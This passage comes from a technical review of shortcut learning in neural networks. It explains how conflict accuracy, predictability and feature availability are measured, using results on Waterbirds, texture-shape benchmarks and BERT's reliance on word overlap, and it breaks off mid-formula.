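With two classes, every answer matches one label or the other, so the two measures add up to 100%. An error rate well above 50% is then strong evidence for the shortcut. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* with systems that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic speech. They applied MP3 compression to all the genuine recordings in training and to all the synthetic ones at test. The error rate of one classifier, a Gaussian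 mixture model, rose from 7.92% on the original data to 99.99%. A classifier with no useful information would be wrong about half the time, so this one must have detected the compression almost perfectly and taken it as a sign of genuine speech. When they swapped loudness normalisation between the classes in the same way, the error rate was only 8.44%, so the classifier had hardly used loudness.

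With more than two classes, the network can also give an answer that matches neither label. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits in textures that could be correlated with the digit's class. A 3 drawn in the texture of the 7s can be classified as a 3, a 7 or any of eight other digits. In one condition, conflict accuracy was 58.9% and the texture-choice rate was 5.1%. The remaining 36% of answers were spread over the other eight digits, an average of 4.5% each. The network therefore chose the texture's digit barely more often than the average other wrong digit, and most of its errors were ordinary misreadings. Judging by conflict accuracy alone, texture could have caused every error.

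Robotics researchers now use the same pair of measures. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots that follow verbal instructions. It pairs each instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training, then records how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often it attempts the task suggested by the cue. A trial in which the robot starts the instructed task but drops the object counts towards neither measure.

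### Four versions of the test images

Low conflict accuracy can mean that the network never learned to recognise the object, or that it can recognise the object but gives more weight to the shortcut. Park and colleagues tell these two cases apart by testing each network on four versions of the images.

| Version | What the image contains | What a result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Object and texture, correlated as in training | High accuracy rules out a general failure to learn the task |
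| Conflicting | Object of one class, texture of another | High accuracy rules out the shortcut-only label; a high texture-choice rate rules out the ground-truth label |
| Texture suppressed | Object, with the texture weakened or removed | High accuracy rules out an inability to recognise the object |
| Object suppressed | Texture, with the object strongly degraded | A texture-choice rate near chance rules out the idea that texture alone is enough to determine the answer |

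Matched accuracy serves mainly as a check on the other three. A network that fails everywhere has no learned label worth describing.

If a network does badly on conflicting images but well on texture-suppressed ones, the texture must be causing its errors, much as backgrounds did for the networks Kirichenko and colleagues studied. If it does badly on both, it may have learned nothing useful about the objects, or suppressing the texture may have made the images too different from those it was trained on.

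If a network often chooses the texture label on object-suppressed images, that is only limited evidence that it prefers texture. With no other information available, it may use the texture even if it would follow the object whenever the object was visible. The suppression is also imperfect. For photographs, Park and colleagues blurred the object, lowered its resolution and contrast, and blended 10% of the result with 90% texture. They had no outlines of the objects, and they describe this version as an approximation.

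### When using the shortcut is optimal

All these scores compare a network with a fixed rule, but even a classifier that makes the best possible use of its training data may rely on the shortcut. For example, the visible parts of the bird in a blurred photograph might favour "landbird" by 3 to 1. If 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background and both kinds are equally common, water behind the bird favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. If the blur is also unrelated to the background, the combined odds are 19 to 3 for "waterbird", or 86%, so "waterbird" is the better guess for pictures from the same source as the training data. The background would add no useful information only if the classifier could always identify the bird with certainty.

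Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore measure how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the optimal classifier does. They generate data from two numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Positive values of each suggest class 1 and negative values suggest class 0. After training, they present $n$ probe inputs spread evenly over the possible combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and compute

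$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's answer, coded as 1 or 0. The paper's stated range of −1 to +1 requires this coding, since answers coded as +1 and −1 would double it. A network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

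On a balanced set of probes, the first term is the average change in the share of inputs the network assigns to class 1 when the shortcut switches from negative to positive. The second term is the same change for the core feature. For the Waterbirds network, with the four groups weighted equally, the terms are 0.345 for the background and 0.577 for the bird, so reliance is 0.345 − 0.577 = −0.232.

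Shortcut bias is then

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

This example uses 400 probes, 100 for each combination of signs. The network's column in this table is invented, and the optimal column approximates one of the settings Hermann and colleagues used.

| Core feature | Shortcut feature | Optimal classifier: class 1 | Network: class 1 |
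|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 100 | 100 |
| Positive | Negative | 84 | 60 |
| Negative | Positive | 16 | 40 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The network's sums are $100 - 60 + 40 - 0 = 80$ for the shortcut and $100 + 60 - 40 - 0 = 120$ for the core feature, so its reliance is $\frac{2}{400}(80-120) = -0.20$. The optimal classifier's sums are 32 and 168, which give −0.68. The shortcut bias is therefore $-0.20-(-0.68) = +0.48$. The network still relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut, and its majority answer is correct in all four rows, but it uses the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does.

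The optimal column comes from the following setting. Within each class, $z_s$ and $z_c$ follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1 and correlation $\sigma$, centred on $(\mu_s,\mu_c)$ for class 1 and on $(-\mu_s,-\mu_c)$ for class 0. The optimal classifier adds the two features with weights proportional to

$$w_s = \mu_s - \sigma\mu_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c = \mu_c - \sigma\mu_s.$$

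If the core feature's sign is right 90% of the time and the shortcut's sign is right 85% of the time, then $\mu_c = 1.28$ and $\mu_s = 1.04$. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the weights are 0.66 for the core feature and 0.27 for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight is zero only when $\mu_s = \sigma\mu_c$, because the shortcut then adds no information beyond the core feature.

Nobody knows how the optimal classifier would behave on Waterbirds, because that depends on how clearly each photograph shows the bird. Converting the reliance of −0.232 into a shortcut bias therefore requires further assumptions.

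Spreading the probes evenly also makes the score depend partly on how the network extrapolates. Hermann and colleagues let each feature range up to three times its class average in either direction, so some probes combine a strongly positive shortcut with a strongly negative core feature. In the setting above, the most extreme of these is more than seven standard deviations from the centre of either class, after allowing for the correlation. A training set of 3,200 examples, the size they used, would almost certainly contain nothing like it. Two networks that behave identically on realistic inputs could therefore get different scores.

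The same problem is worse with a diagonal training set, because every conflicting combination is new to the network. Its answers on those combinations help reveal its inductive bias, but they don't show a preference learned from conflicting evidence, because the training set had no evidence about which label to prefer.

### The dispute over texture

The best-known test with conflicting cues concerns shape and texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to give objects of one class the surface texture of another. They found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified these images by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. The benchmark has 1,280 images from 16 broad classes. Its main score, shape bias, is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither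 don't enter the score.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that this ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that matches the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same shape bias as one that matches them 80% and 20% of the time. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. For example, they found that adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, raised the measured preference for shape on the 2019 benchmark but didn't improve recognition of either cue on their own images.

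Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the network is allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their usual classes, the answers matched the shape for 4% of the images, the texture for 21%, and neither for the rest. When they restricted the choice to a preselected set of classes, the answers matched the shape for 20% and the texture for 30%. Based on these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

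Some of the images also don't clearly show what they are supposed to. Style transfer can leave traces of an object's outline in the texture, or let one cue obscure the other. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture, agreement was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers a larger area than the shape. They also note that people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

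One could defend the original test's use of style transfer as a compromise. Geirhos and colleagues had considered purer images such as sketches, but these differed too much from the photographs on which the networks had trained. Kim and colleagues accept this risk. Their alternative uses cleaner images of shapes and textures from classes that networks can recognise, and it scores each cue by how high the correct class ranks among all the network's answers. This score recovers information that the ratio loses. However, ten of its classes were chosen for distinctive shapes and ten for distinctive textures, so a difference between the two scores could partly reflect the choice of classes.

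Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time, instead of using conflicting images, and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A newer training procedure raised the 28% to 62%, so this reliance isn't fixed by the architecture.

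Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. A larger loss of accuracy could then reflect a harsher treatment of the image instead of a greater reliance on shape. To compare like with like, they measured how far each treatment reduced the separation between classes:

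$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $J$ is the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them, computed from a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. At similar values of $J$, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the shapes, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

The matching may not fully explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled pieces with a smooth distortion, and used a Gaussian blur where Burgert and colleagues had used a filter that preserves edges. In a preliminary comparison without matching, four of their five convolutional networks already lost more accuracy from the blur. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the treatments, networks and image measurements they chose. Researchers still dispute what these networks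 rely on.

Jiang and colleagues also note that the two kinds of test measure different things. Images with conflicting cues show which cue determines the network's answer, and suppressing a cue shows how much accuracy the network loses without it. A network could need local shape to recognise most photographs and still choose the texture when the two conflict, so the 2019 and 2025 results could both be right. Conflicting images are the more direct evidence of which label a network has learned.

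Researchers still report the older kind of score. Girija's *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) presents a method that lowers the texture bias of a ResNet-50 from 55.11% to 29.73%. Kim and colleagues had measured a texture preference of 77% for a ResNet-50 on the 2019 benchmark. These figures are hard to compare without the separate rates for shape, texture and neither.

Waterbirds avoids several of these problems. It has only two classes, so when the bird and background conflict, every answer matches one of them. The conflicting pictures were made in the same way as the aligned ones, and the training set includes some conflicting pictures. The background covers more of the image than the bird, but this is also true in training, so any advantage it gives the background is part of what the network learned, not an artefact of the test.

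## How closely the shortcut matches the label

Predictability is how well a candidate label matches the ground-truth label on the training data. For Waterbirds, most papers report that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Other measures can express this same relationship as 0.90 or 0.54 bits.

### Three measures of predictability

The simplest measure is the agreement rate $a$, the share of training examples on which a candidate label $g$ matches the ground-truth label $y$. Hermann and colleagues call it "predictivity".

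Lim and colleagues define predictability as an average product. They code the two classes as +1 and −1, so the product of the two labels is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree. Over $n$ examples the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\,y(x_i) = a-(1-a) = 2a-1.$$

Park and colleagues use mutual information, the number of bits that the shortcut feature $T$ reveals about the class $Y$. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes and the disagreements fall evenly on the $K-1$ wrong ones. Then

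$$I(Y;T) = \log_2 K + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

| Agreement rate | Average product (two classes) | Bits, two classes | Bits, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 2.54 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2.88 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 3.21 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 |

With two classes, raising the shortcut's agreement with the label from 95% to 100% adds more information about the label than raising it from 50% to 75%. A feature that agrees with the label half the time is already informative when there are ten classes, because chance agreement is only 10%.

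Agreement and mutual information can differ. Labeling every picture "landbird" agrees with 76.8% of the Waterbirds training labels but gives zero bits of information about them, because the label never varies. A two-class label that is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one that is right 95% of the time, since a network can reverse it.

Lim and colleagues define their measure as an average product, but the values they report are agreement rates. For the colour label on Colored-MNIST, where colour matches the digit class 95% of the time, they give 0.950, while the average product would be 0.90. This doesn't change any ranking, because the average product, $2a-1$, rises with the agreement rate $a$. It could mislead readers comparing papers, since anyone who took 0.950 as an average product would infer an agreement rate of 97.5%.

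### The rules that the networks learned

The next table applies all three measures to the candidate rules for Waterbirds, using the group counts in *SwordBench* (2026). The classes are unequal, so the maximum is 0.78 bits instead of 1 and the formula above doesn't apply. The bits are calculated directly from the counts instead.

| Rule | Agreement in training | Average product | Bits | Test images on which it differs from the truth |
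|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (ground truth) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0% |
| "Both" | 98.8% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 11.1% |
| "Either" | 96.2% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 38.9% |
| Background | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 50.0% |
| Always "landbird" | 76.8% | 0.54 | 0 | 22.2% |

Lim and colleagues give 0.987 for the "both" rule, close to the 0.988 that the counts imply. Waterbirds on land, the only group the rule misclassifies, are about 1% of the training images but 11% of the test images. A network could therefore follow the rule with about 1% training error and misclassify the whole group at test time.

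The counts may also explain why a network might come closer to the "both" rule than to the "either" rule. A network that follows the background alone misclassifies 240 training images. Learning to recognise landbirds on water would correct 184 of them and produce the "both" rule, while learning to recognise waterbirds on land would correct only 56 and produce the "either" rule. Lim and colleagues' network did classify far more landbirds on water correctly than waterbirds on land. But a general tendency to predict the more common class would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is correct.

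For CelebA, Lim and colleagues report a predictability of 0.991 for the rule "blond and a woman". The rule misclassifies blond men, who make up about 0.9% of both the training and the test images. *ASPIRE* (2023) describes its test sets as balanced between majority and minority groups, but for CelebA it reports 19,782 majority images and 180 minority images. For Dogs vs Cats, the learned rule has a predictability of 0.975, but it would misclassify about 25% of a test set with four equal groups.

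Predictability can't explain these outcomes by itself. The ground-truth label has an agreement rate of 100%, so if networks always learned the most predictive label, they would never learn anything else. Predictability does determine how much training accuracy a network loses by following a different rule.

### From chance agreement to a perfect match

Park and colleagues varied the agreement rate by blending a texture into each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of object, and setting how often the texture matched the object's class. They used six pretrained networks to compute features for each image, and used the raw pixels as a seventh set of features. They kept the pretrained networks fixed, or "frozen", and trained only a simple classifier, called a probe, on the features of the textured images. The table gives averages over the seven sets of features and three repetitions.

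| Agreement rate | Accuracy on matched images | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate | Accuracy with texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

Conflict accuracy drops by 12 points between 10% and 75% agreement, then by almost 34 points between 75% and 100%. Park and colleagues summarise the trend as a slope of −0.187 per unit of agreement, which matches a line through only the first four rows. That line would predict a conflict accuracy of about 41% at 100% agreement, but they observed 11%.

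A calculation with odds helps explain why the effect is concentrated near the top. Seeing a texture favours its class over any other particular class by odds of

$$\frac{a(K-1)}{1-a}\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

With ten classes, the odds favoring the texture's class over any one other class are 9 to 1 at 50% agreement, 27 to 1 at 75%, 171 to 1 at 95% and 891 to 1 at 99%. If texture and object give independent evidence, an optimal classifier follows the object over the texture only when the evidence from the object exceeds these odds. At 100% agreement the odds are infinite, so no evidence from the object could outweigh the texture.

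The last column shows how well the probes recognised objects once Park and colleagues suppressed the texture. At 75% agreement, they still did almost as well as before, so texture had mostly been outweighing what they had learned about the objects. At 100%, they recognised barely a third of the objects, apparently because they had learned much less about them, although the training images contained the same ones.

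The pattern held with fainter and stronger textures. As agreement rose from chance to 100%, conflict accuracy fell from 70.4% to 28.2% with the faintest textures and from 52.0% to 7.8% with the strongest. On ten classes of textured digits, it fell from 38.3% at 75% agreement to 0.5% at 100%.

Degrading the training images didn't help as long as the texture remained predictive. With perfect agreement, accuracy on conflicting CIFAR-10 images was still 5.6%. Two probes on the same pretrained transformer had almost identical accuracy on matched images, 89.4% and 89.1%, but the one trained at 50% agreement scored 72.5% on conflicting images and the one trained on degraded images with perfect agreement scored 3.7%.

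Because the features were frozen, these results describe only what a new classifier learns from them. Park and colleagues also trained all the parameters of two kinds of network. These networks depended on texture at lower agreement rates than the new classifiers did. At 50% agreement, they chose the texture's class for 55.8% of conflicting images and the object's class for 15.4%. They were also worse at recognising objects, with a conflict accuracy of 30.5% when the texture carried no information, so texture had to outweigh weaker evidence of the object's class.

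The networks were then trained further on images in which texture strongly predicted the class. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the conflict accuracy of the networks that had started at chance agreement fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and the rate at which they chose the texture rose from 6.8% to 82.7%. After 48 epochs, every network chose the texture every time, regardless of its earlier training.

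Earlier training had a longer-lasting effect in the experiment with digits. If texture had matched the digit 25% of the time at first, a small convolutional network still had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% after one epoch of biased training, compared with 3.2% if texture had always matched. How quickly the benefit disappears therefore depends on the task and the network. For anyone adapting an existing network to new data, the agreement rate in the new data matters at least as much as the rate in the original data.

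### Between 95% and 100%

Park and colleagues tested nothing between 75% and 100%, the range that includes Waterbirds. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested part of that range with two ten-class datasets, one in which each digit had a typical colour and one in which each CIFAR-10 object class had a typical kind of image corruption. These are the conflict accuracies of ordinarily trained networks.

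| Agreement rate | Conflicting share | Coloured digits | Corrupted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 75.2% | 39.4% |
| 98% | 2% | 58.1% | 22.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 44.8% | 14.2% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 28.2% | 10.5% |

Networks trained without the correlation scored 96.4% on the digits and 80.0% on the objects, which means that much of the drop in object accuracy had already occurred at 95% agreement. *SelecMix* (2022) reports similar figures for ordinary training. Accuracy on the coloured digits was 59.3% at 98% agreement and 44.1% at 99%, and accuracy on the corrupted objects was 21.4% and 16.3% at the same levels.

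For the digits, conflict accuracy fell by roughly 13 to 17 points each time the conflicting share halved. This decline is steady per halving but very steep per percentage point, so a sweep that jumps from 75% to 100% agreement between shortcut and label would make it look like a sudden collapse.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) used synthetic data to measure how long a network takes to learn the core feature. The strength of the correlation between the shortcut and the label made little difference up to a threshold, above which the time rose sharply. So when the shortcut matches the label in 99% of training examples, low accuracy on examples where the two conflict may partly depend on when training stops.

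Evidence from photographs is less detailed. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) varied the correlation between age and gender in CelebA portraits by including $n$ times as many old men as young men, and $n$ times as many young women as old women. Agreement is 50% at $n = 1$ and 89% at $n = 8$, and test accuracy fell as $n$ rose. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues compared only 95% and 100% agreement, and worst-group accuracy was much lower at 100%. Testing Waterbirds at levels between those two would show whether the halving pattern holds for photographs.

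Networks can also learn much more from a few conflicting examples than they usually do in ordinary training. Nam and colleagues trained a deliberately biased network alongside a second one, whose training gave more weight to the examples the first handled poorly. At 99.5% agreement, the second network scored 63.5% on conflicting digits, more than twice the score from ordinary training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that another weighting method's worst-group accuracy on coloured digits fell only from 98.4% to 95.1% as agreement rose from 80% to 99%. The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable because their set-ups differ.

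### The share of conflicting examples and their number

Raising the agreement rate in a training set of fixed size reduces both the share and the number of conflicting examples. If Nam and colleagues used all 60,000 of MNIST's training digits, the conflicting ones fell from 3,000 to 300 as their share fell from 5% to 0.5%. Either change could have lowered the accuracy. Comparisons between datasets can also be confounded. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found lower worst-group accuracy, in several cases below 10%, on datasets with a stronger correlation, but those datasets also had two small groups instead of one.

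Adding data at a fixed agreement rate increases the number of conflicting examples without changing their share. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) did this with coloured digits. An ordinarily trained network scored 69.0% on data with a changed correlation after training on 500 examples, and 90.0% after 2,000. Networks trained on grey digits scored 82.0% and 93.0%, so some of the improvement came from learning the digits better. But the gap between colour and grey also shrank, from 13 points to 3. More conflicting examples therefore helped even at a fixed share, though the number of aligned examples also grew.

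In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues similarly modelled the gap between a group's training and test performance as $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. The formula predicts a gap about 8 times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In a strongly regularised network trained to do well on its worst group, the gap in accuracy was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 for landbirds on land. The smaller group had the larger gap, as predicted, but the gap was about 15 times as large, so group size doesn't account for the whole difference.

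Sagawa and colleagues' work on network size provides evidence that the share of examples that break the shortcut matters. They removed CelebA training images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, blond men, which left 3.4% of the images. The number of blond men stayed at 1,387, while their share rose from 0.9% to 25%. A large network trained on this subset misclassified 15.1% of the images in its worst group, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the images.

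On Waterbirds, the same procedure leaves 224 images and reduces the conflicting ones from 240 to 112. Even so, large models trained on this subset did about as well as or better than the best small model trained on everything, which misclassified 26.6% of its worst group. Large models trained on everything misclassified at least 42.4% of theirs. This fits the paper's explanation that training favours solutions with less to memorise. A model that uses a noisy core feature must memorise some fraction of all the examples, so deleting aligned examples leaves it with less to memorise relative to a model that uses the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues also prove a theorem for the extreme case in which at most one example in 2,001 conflicts.

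Deleting images this way also changes the class balance. Blond people go from 15% of the CelebA training set to half of it, which could by itself make a network more likely to predict "blond". Waterbirds offers a way to separate the effects. Keeping all 240 conflicting images, plus 56 images of waterbirds on water and 184 of landbirds on land, would give a set of 480 with 50% agreement, and waterbirds would still make up 23% of it. If a network trained on this set did much better on waterbirds on land than one trained on the full set, the improvement could not be due to more conflicting images or a change in class balance.

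Class balance clearly mattered in an experiment with tissue images from different hospitals. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) kept 100 examples of the rarer class and varied the size of the more common class. The hospital feature always appeared in 90% of the rarer class and 10% of the more common one. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital feature was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose when the more common class was moderately larger, then fell when that class was 30 times as large as the rarer one. The rarer class had about ten conflicting examples in every case, so neither their number nor their share of that class can explain the changes.

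A shortcut can also affect a network when it appears in very few images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that 100 images with a particular context, such as dim light or grass, were enough for networks to associate that context with a class, even though those images made up less than 0.2% of the training data. In some cases 10 or 20 were enough. A context this rare carries at most about 0.02 bits of information about the class, because it is absent from nearly every image. Predictability averaged over the training set can therefore be low even when a shortcut strongly affects predictions on the few images containing it. For such a feature, one should also report how often images containing it belong to the associated class.

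### More than the optimal response

The calculation with odds shows that some sensitivity to the agreement rate is reasonable. Hermann and colleagues tested how sensitive networks are by varying the background's agreement rate on Waterbirds while the kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time. They trained ResNet-18s from random starting parameters on 1,200 images and tested them separately on aligned and conflicting images. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy rose sharply on aligned images and fell sharply on conflicting ones, while the optimal classifier's accuracy changed much less.

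Networks trained on CelebA to predict the dataset's "attractive" label also responded to smiling more strongly than its ability to predict that label justified.

The optimal classifier responds little because a clearly identified bird, which matches the label 99% of the time, outweighs a background that matches it 95% of the time. But a ResNet-18 trained on only 1,200 images can't identify birds perfectly, so the background can help it predict the label, as with the blurred photograph earlier. The excess sensitivity could therefore reflect how hard the birds are to recognise, how easy the backgrounds are, or both. Hermann and colleagues group these possibilities under availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use a feature.

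At the same agreement rate, accuracy can differ greatly depending on which attribute is the label. Nam and colleagues trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, on data in which the two matched 99% of the time. On test images with every combination equally common, the digit network scored 50.3% and the colour network 99.97%.

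## What makes a shortcut easy to learn

In Nam and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, digit and colour predicted each other equally well. A difference in predictability therefore can't explain why the network trained to identify the colour did so much better than the one trained to identify the digit.

In 2020, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that when two image features predict the label equally well, a network usually favours the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from the network's activations before training. In 2023, Hermann and colleagues introduced the term availability for the factors that make a network more likely to use a feature than its predictive value would justify, and they varied availability and predictability separately.

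### Amplification and nesting

Each synthetic example starts as the two numbers described earlier, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each feature's class averages determine how well it predicts the label. The researchers then turn the two numbers into an input $x$ with 100 numbers.

1. Pick a random direction $w_i$ in 100-dimensional space for each feature.
2. Compute $e_i = \alpha_i w_i z_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the feature's amplification.
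3. To nest a feature, pass $e_i$ through $\eta_i$ layers of a random network.
4. Add the two results to get $x$.

A feature is amplified if its values span a wide range or if it recurs in many parts of the input. The more deeply a feature is nested, the more nonlinear layers a network has to undo to recover it.

Amplifying a feature makes training pick it up faster, even though it adds no information. Anyone who knows $\alpha_i$ can divide by it, so the optimal classifier gives the same answers at every setting. The effect on training speed can be seen in a linear classifier $f(x)=v\cdot x$. If the two directions are perpendicular, the classifier's response to $z_i$ is $\alpha_i(v\cdot w_i)$. A training step on one example moves $v$ in proportion to $x$, which changes $v\cdot w_i$ in proportion to $\alpha_i$, so the response changes in proportion to $\alpha_i^2$. If the shortcut is amplified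 64 times as much as an equally predictive core feature, the response to it at first grows 4,096 times as fast.

With squared error, a linear classifier has a single best solution that doesn't depend on amplification, so the weight on the core feature can still reach its best value if training lasts long enough. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks had relatively little shortcut bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

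Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units and used ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. As in the earlier example of an optimal classifier, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. When the shortcut was also 90% accurate, the networks relied more on it once it was amplified more than the core feature. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The pattern was similar with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

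However, a positive shortcut bias does not always mean a preference for the shortcut, as the earlier example with 400 probes showed. The paper's example bias of 0.53 would mean a strong preference if both features were equally predictive, but not if the shortcut were right only 85% of the time.

Hermann and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the data fixed. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Among networks with two hidden layers, those with ReLU or tanh, another nonlinear function, had a larger bias than those with linear units. They support this with a proof for simplified two-layer networks.

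In the nesting experiment, both features had the same amplification, and only the core feature was hidden behind extra layers. The networks again favoured the feature that was easier to recover. This experiment had three runs per setting instead of ten.

### Pixel area and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues next encoded the two numbers in images. Each image had a circle and a square at random positions, with the shortcut feature setting the circle's colour and the core feature setting the square's. The square covered 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle covered between one and five times as many. When each colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18's shortcut bias grew with the size of the circle. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

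This result is easy to interpret because a large circle reveals its colour no more exactly than a small one. It also suggests that backgrounds are such common shortcuts partly because they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

To test that idea on Waterbirds, the researchers built training sets of 800 to 1,200 images, half waterbirds and half landbirds, with eight species of each. They used outlines of the birds to change the backgrounds without altering the birds, and measured accuracy on 400 images in which the background conflicted with the type of bird.

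| Manipulation | Range | Effect on accuracy for conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Bird size | 5% to 95% | Rose as the bird grew |
| Background removal | One to eight of the cells around the bird in a 3×3 grid | Rose as cells disappeared |
| Background colour | Full colour or grey | Higher with grey |
| Fine detail in the background | Original to heavily blurred | Rose with blurring |
| Background noise | None to strong, of two kinds | Rose with noise |

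At least 500 networks were trained for each type of manipulation. Manipulating the background also affected a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet features and a newly trained final layer. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer were consistent with these results. A network trained on large birds seemed to focus on the bird, while one trained on smaller birds focused mainly on the background.

Blurring, noise and the removal of cells destroy information, so even the optimal classifier would have to rely less on the background. Removing all eight cells leaves hardly any background to use. Enlarging the bird shrinks the background but also makes the bird's details clearer, so it may help by making the core feature easier to recognise. The Waterbirds results therefore confirm that these properties of a background affect how much a network relies on it, but they don't separate availability from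 predictability as well as the synthetic data do.

### Extractability in language models

Language model researchers use a closely related concept, extractability, which is how easily a model can detect a feature given what it learned in pretraining. Interest in it comes from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT tended to answer yes when the two sentences shared their words. For example, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet a separate classifier could read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so BERT contained the information it needed but apparently didn't use it.

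Some of that failure may come from unfamiliar sentence constructions rather than a preference for overlapping words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested BERT on sentence pairs with high overlap where the right answer was no. BERT got 12.9% right on a challenge set designed to expose the shortcut, but 82.5% on pairs from the ordinary dataset. The challenge set uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which BERT may process poorly.

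Joshi and colleagues also point out that word overlap differs from a background. Replacing a shared word usually changes the right answer, and so does removing "not" from a sentence that contradicts another. Even a perfect reader has to use such features, although none of them settles the answer alone. A model can therefore be right to be sensitive to them, as long as it doesn't ignore the rest of the sentence.

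Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked whether extractability could predict which feature a model would use. They measured it by minimum description length, or MDL, the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the sentences. The labels are sent in blocks. After each block, a classifier trained on all the labels sent so far assigns probabilities to the labels in the next block, and sending a label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL, because most of its labels take very few bits to send.

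Relative extractability is the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{core})},$$

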